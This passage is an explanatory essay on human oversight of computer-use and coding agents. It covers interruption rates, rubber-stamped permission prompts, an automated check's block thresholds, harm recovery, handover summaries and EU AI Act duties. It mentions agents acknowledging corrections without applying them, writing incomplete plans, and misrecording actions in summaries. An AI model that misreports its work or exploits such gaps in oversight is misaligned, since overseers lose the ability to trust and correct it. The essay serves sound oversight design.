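A handback here means the agent took at least one more action after the user intervened. Someone who steps in near the end leaves the agent little to do, so timing may explain part of the low handback rate in the takeover group. The groups are also less reliable than they look in the table. The clustering method returns as many groups as the researchers ask for, and dividing 20 people into four groups leaves an average of only five in each. All participants were in their twenties.

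If an agent could predict when its user would want to step in, it could ask at those moments and otherwise carry on. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction and tested them on 251 steps, including 37 where the user had intervened. Their best model was right on 85.3% of the steps, which is no better than always predicting that the user will not intervene, though it did catch 8 of the 37 interventions, with 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, caught 21 when given two examples and allowed to reason first, but it raised 74 false alarms.

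The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is a gain in percentage points over untrained models that got fewer than a quarter of the steps right. Newer models may do much better than that baseline.

Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a working agent. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier version. Only four people used both agents. The new one also asked for confirmation less often, and users may simply have liked that.

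### How often people interrupt a coding agent

Anthropic has much more data, from people using its coding agent, Claude Code. According to its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn took about 45 seconds. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

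Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they stop approving every action and instead watch for problems. That seems plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

About one in seven interruptions of an AI agent involved the user clearly taking the work back, among 500,000 that Anthropic had Claude classify by reason. In these cases, the user had received enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step personally (7%). More often, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%), or the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

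Anthropic also used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Of these actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so many long tasks would have none and others would have several.

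Asking the user to approve each action is a weak safeguard because people quickly stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

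The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the difference is very large. Claude Code has used the automated check by default on individual and team plans since August 2026.

The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it would not catch a reversible mistake such as booking the wrong hotel. It can also trigger a takeover, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Someone who has been away for two hours may then have to judge individual commands just when the agent is trying something unusual, much like a pilot whose autopilot disconnects after a long quiet period.

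### Preventing bad actions and correcting them

An oversight method can reduce harm by making the agent less likely to do something wrong or by helping the user correct it when it does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, which compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user.

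The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on whether users encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users' success at intervening did not improve as much.

In a hypothetical example, agents without a plan take a problematic action in 40 of 100 tasks, and users correct half of them, which leaves 20. With a plan, agents take such an action in only 20 of 100 tasks, and users again correct half, which leaves 10. A company that reported only the drop from 20 to 10 could easily conclude that the plan had made users better at taking over, even though they corrected the same share of problematic actions.

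The interviews suggest that correction is hard partly because users had to recognise when their judgement was needed, as well as have the controls to intervene. For example, a "Confirm" button for a €45 payment looks the same whether or not the date is wrong.

### Correcting the agent and letting it continue

A user who steps in may prefer to correct the agent and let it finish. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 165 web tasks, using six models released by late 2025. They let each agent work on an incomplete or wrong request, then interrupted it 60% of the way through with a message that added, changed or withdrew a requirement.

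When the message added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55% of the tasks; it would have completed 13% without the message. The other five models completed between 23% and 44%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption, so a user who sees no sign of the change by then has good reason to step in again.

Some of the failures would have happened without the interruption. Zou and colleagues did not report how often the agents succeeded when they had the full request from the start, and some of these tasks are hard anyway. In the tests with an added requirement, only one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, failed because of the message.

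In one of the paper's examples, an agent was comparing the walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" box, so its answer was for the wrong journey. An agent can acknowledge a correction without applying it, so its reply is weak evidence that the form has changed. The user should check the form itself.

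### Repairing the damage

Sometimes the agent has already done harm, and stopping it is not enough. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious program disguised as a routine software update, which makes the computer join an attack on other machines. The user could disconnect the computer from the network and stop the program, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password.

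To find out which kinds of repair people prefer, Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written recovery plans. Overall, people favoured fast plans aimed narrowly at the problem, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. But when two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's κ = 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

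The preference for speed makes sense if the quick repair leaves the thorough one available. Disconnecting the computer stops the attack in seconds, and the user can still wipe the disk later. Wiping it first takes longer and may destroy the record of what the agent did. Pilots also learn to take the quick step first after a takeover. However, the people in the study judged descriptions of other people's problems. Someone whose own passwords had leaked might care more about thoroughness.

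Li and colleagues then trained a model on these preferences and used it to choose among an agent's proposed repairs in 50 test situations. Human judges rated the chosen repairs 120 Elo points above those of the basic agent, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. The researchers assumed that something had already detected the harm, but detecting it may be the harder part for a user who returns to find a finished task and a positive message from the agent.

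### Plans and pauses

The simplest way to make a takeover easier is to reduce how much the user might have to take over. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight came before the agent acted. The developers set limits on the agent and worked out the plan with it beforehand. They also watched it run and reviewed the result. For example, if a user gives the travel agent no access to her email, she won't have to correct a message it wrote to Ana.

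A plan preview shows the intended steps before the agent starts. People seem to pay attention to plans. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. They may have wanted a different approach, so the higher rate does not show that they caught more dangerous steps. But a plan is a good place to correct an assumption such as "arrive on 14 May", because the change costs nothing before the agent has bought a ticket.

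A stated plan may be incomplete. The agent usually writes it before seeing most of the pages it will visit, and "book a hotel" may involve creating an account, accepting terms and storing a card number. Unless the software enforces the plan, the agent's later actions may not match it. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A user who takes over should treat the plan as a list of things to check and look elsewhere for evidence of what happened.

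Pauses work best just before an important step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Pausing the agent between clicking "Pay" and seeing the receipt is much worse, because the user can't tell whether the payment went through.

Conditions can also change while a task is paused. The fare may rise, or the website may log the user out. The pause may time out too. When a computer-using agent built with Microsoft's tools asks for a human review, the workflow waits for an answer and stops automatically if none comes within a time limit. A user who returns from lunch could find the question gone and the task half done.

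### Logs and handover summaries

Most agents log their actions, but a long list of clicks is hard to use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that current logs were cumbersome, and a new design cut the time people spent finding errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping actions by goal and sub-goal, and showing screenshots or short video replays as evidence. In the Lisbon example, the user would open "Airport transfer" and see the last screen before she pressed stop, without scrolling through 80 clicks.

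Researchers should judge such designs by whether people find and fix the errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes how thorough people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect. In its experiment, people worked on programming tasks in which the agent's work contained no defect, an obvious one or a silent one. Someone could read every line and feel confident but still miss a silent defect.

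A *handover summary* is a short account of the state of the task, written for the person who takes over. There is little direct evidence on how well such summaries work, so the following is a suggestion based on what people seem to need. For the Lisbon trip, it might read:

- **Done:** flight bought, €310; email sent to Ana.
- **Not done:** hotel form complete but not submitted.
- **Unknown:** €45 transfer payment.
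- **Assumed:** conference starts on 15 May; 12 km is near enough.
- **Deadline:** free flight cancellation ends tomorrow at 10:20.

The agent should not be the only source for this summary. If it wrongly recorded the transfer as paid, its summary would repeat the mistake, and the neat layout might make the user less likely to check. The software can list the completed actions using more independent records, such as the sent-mail folder, the bank's list of payments or the version history of a codebase. These records also have gaps. For example, a version history shows which files changed, but would not show that the agent also deleted rows from a database.

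The agent's assumptions are harder to identify, because no outside record contains them. The agent can list the ones it stated, but it may have treated "the conference starts on 15 May" as a fact and so leave it off the list. A practical solution is to show the user the details that several actions depend on, such as dates, names, amounts and addresses, and the source of each. The user can then see that the date came from last year's conference page, even if the agent never flagged it as uncertain.

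### Is a stop button enough?

European law will require more than a stop button for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

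- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

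These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but amendments that the EU institutions agreed in 2026 postponed them. An agent that books holidays or edits ordinary code would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

Suppose a recruitment agent has emailed rejections to 40 of 100 applicants when an overseer notices that it misreads foreign degrees. Stopping the agent protects the other 60, but the overseer still has to find out which of the 40 it wrongly rejected and whether someone else has already taken their interview slots. The overseer also needs the authority to reopen those applications and enough knowledge of foreign degrees to judge them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether the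 overseer is capable of acting from whether a suitable intervention is available.

If regulators and courts take "a safe state" to mean only that the agent takes no further action, an ordinary stop button is enough. A better reading would require the agent to finish or cancel any email it is sending, start nothing new, and leave a record of every decision that someone may need to reverse. A provider could test this by stopping the agent at random points and asking an overseer to list what the agent had done, what it had left unfinished and what they could still undo.
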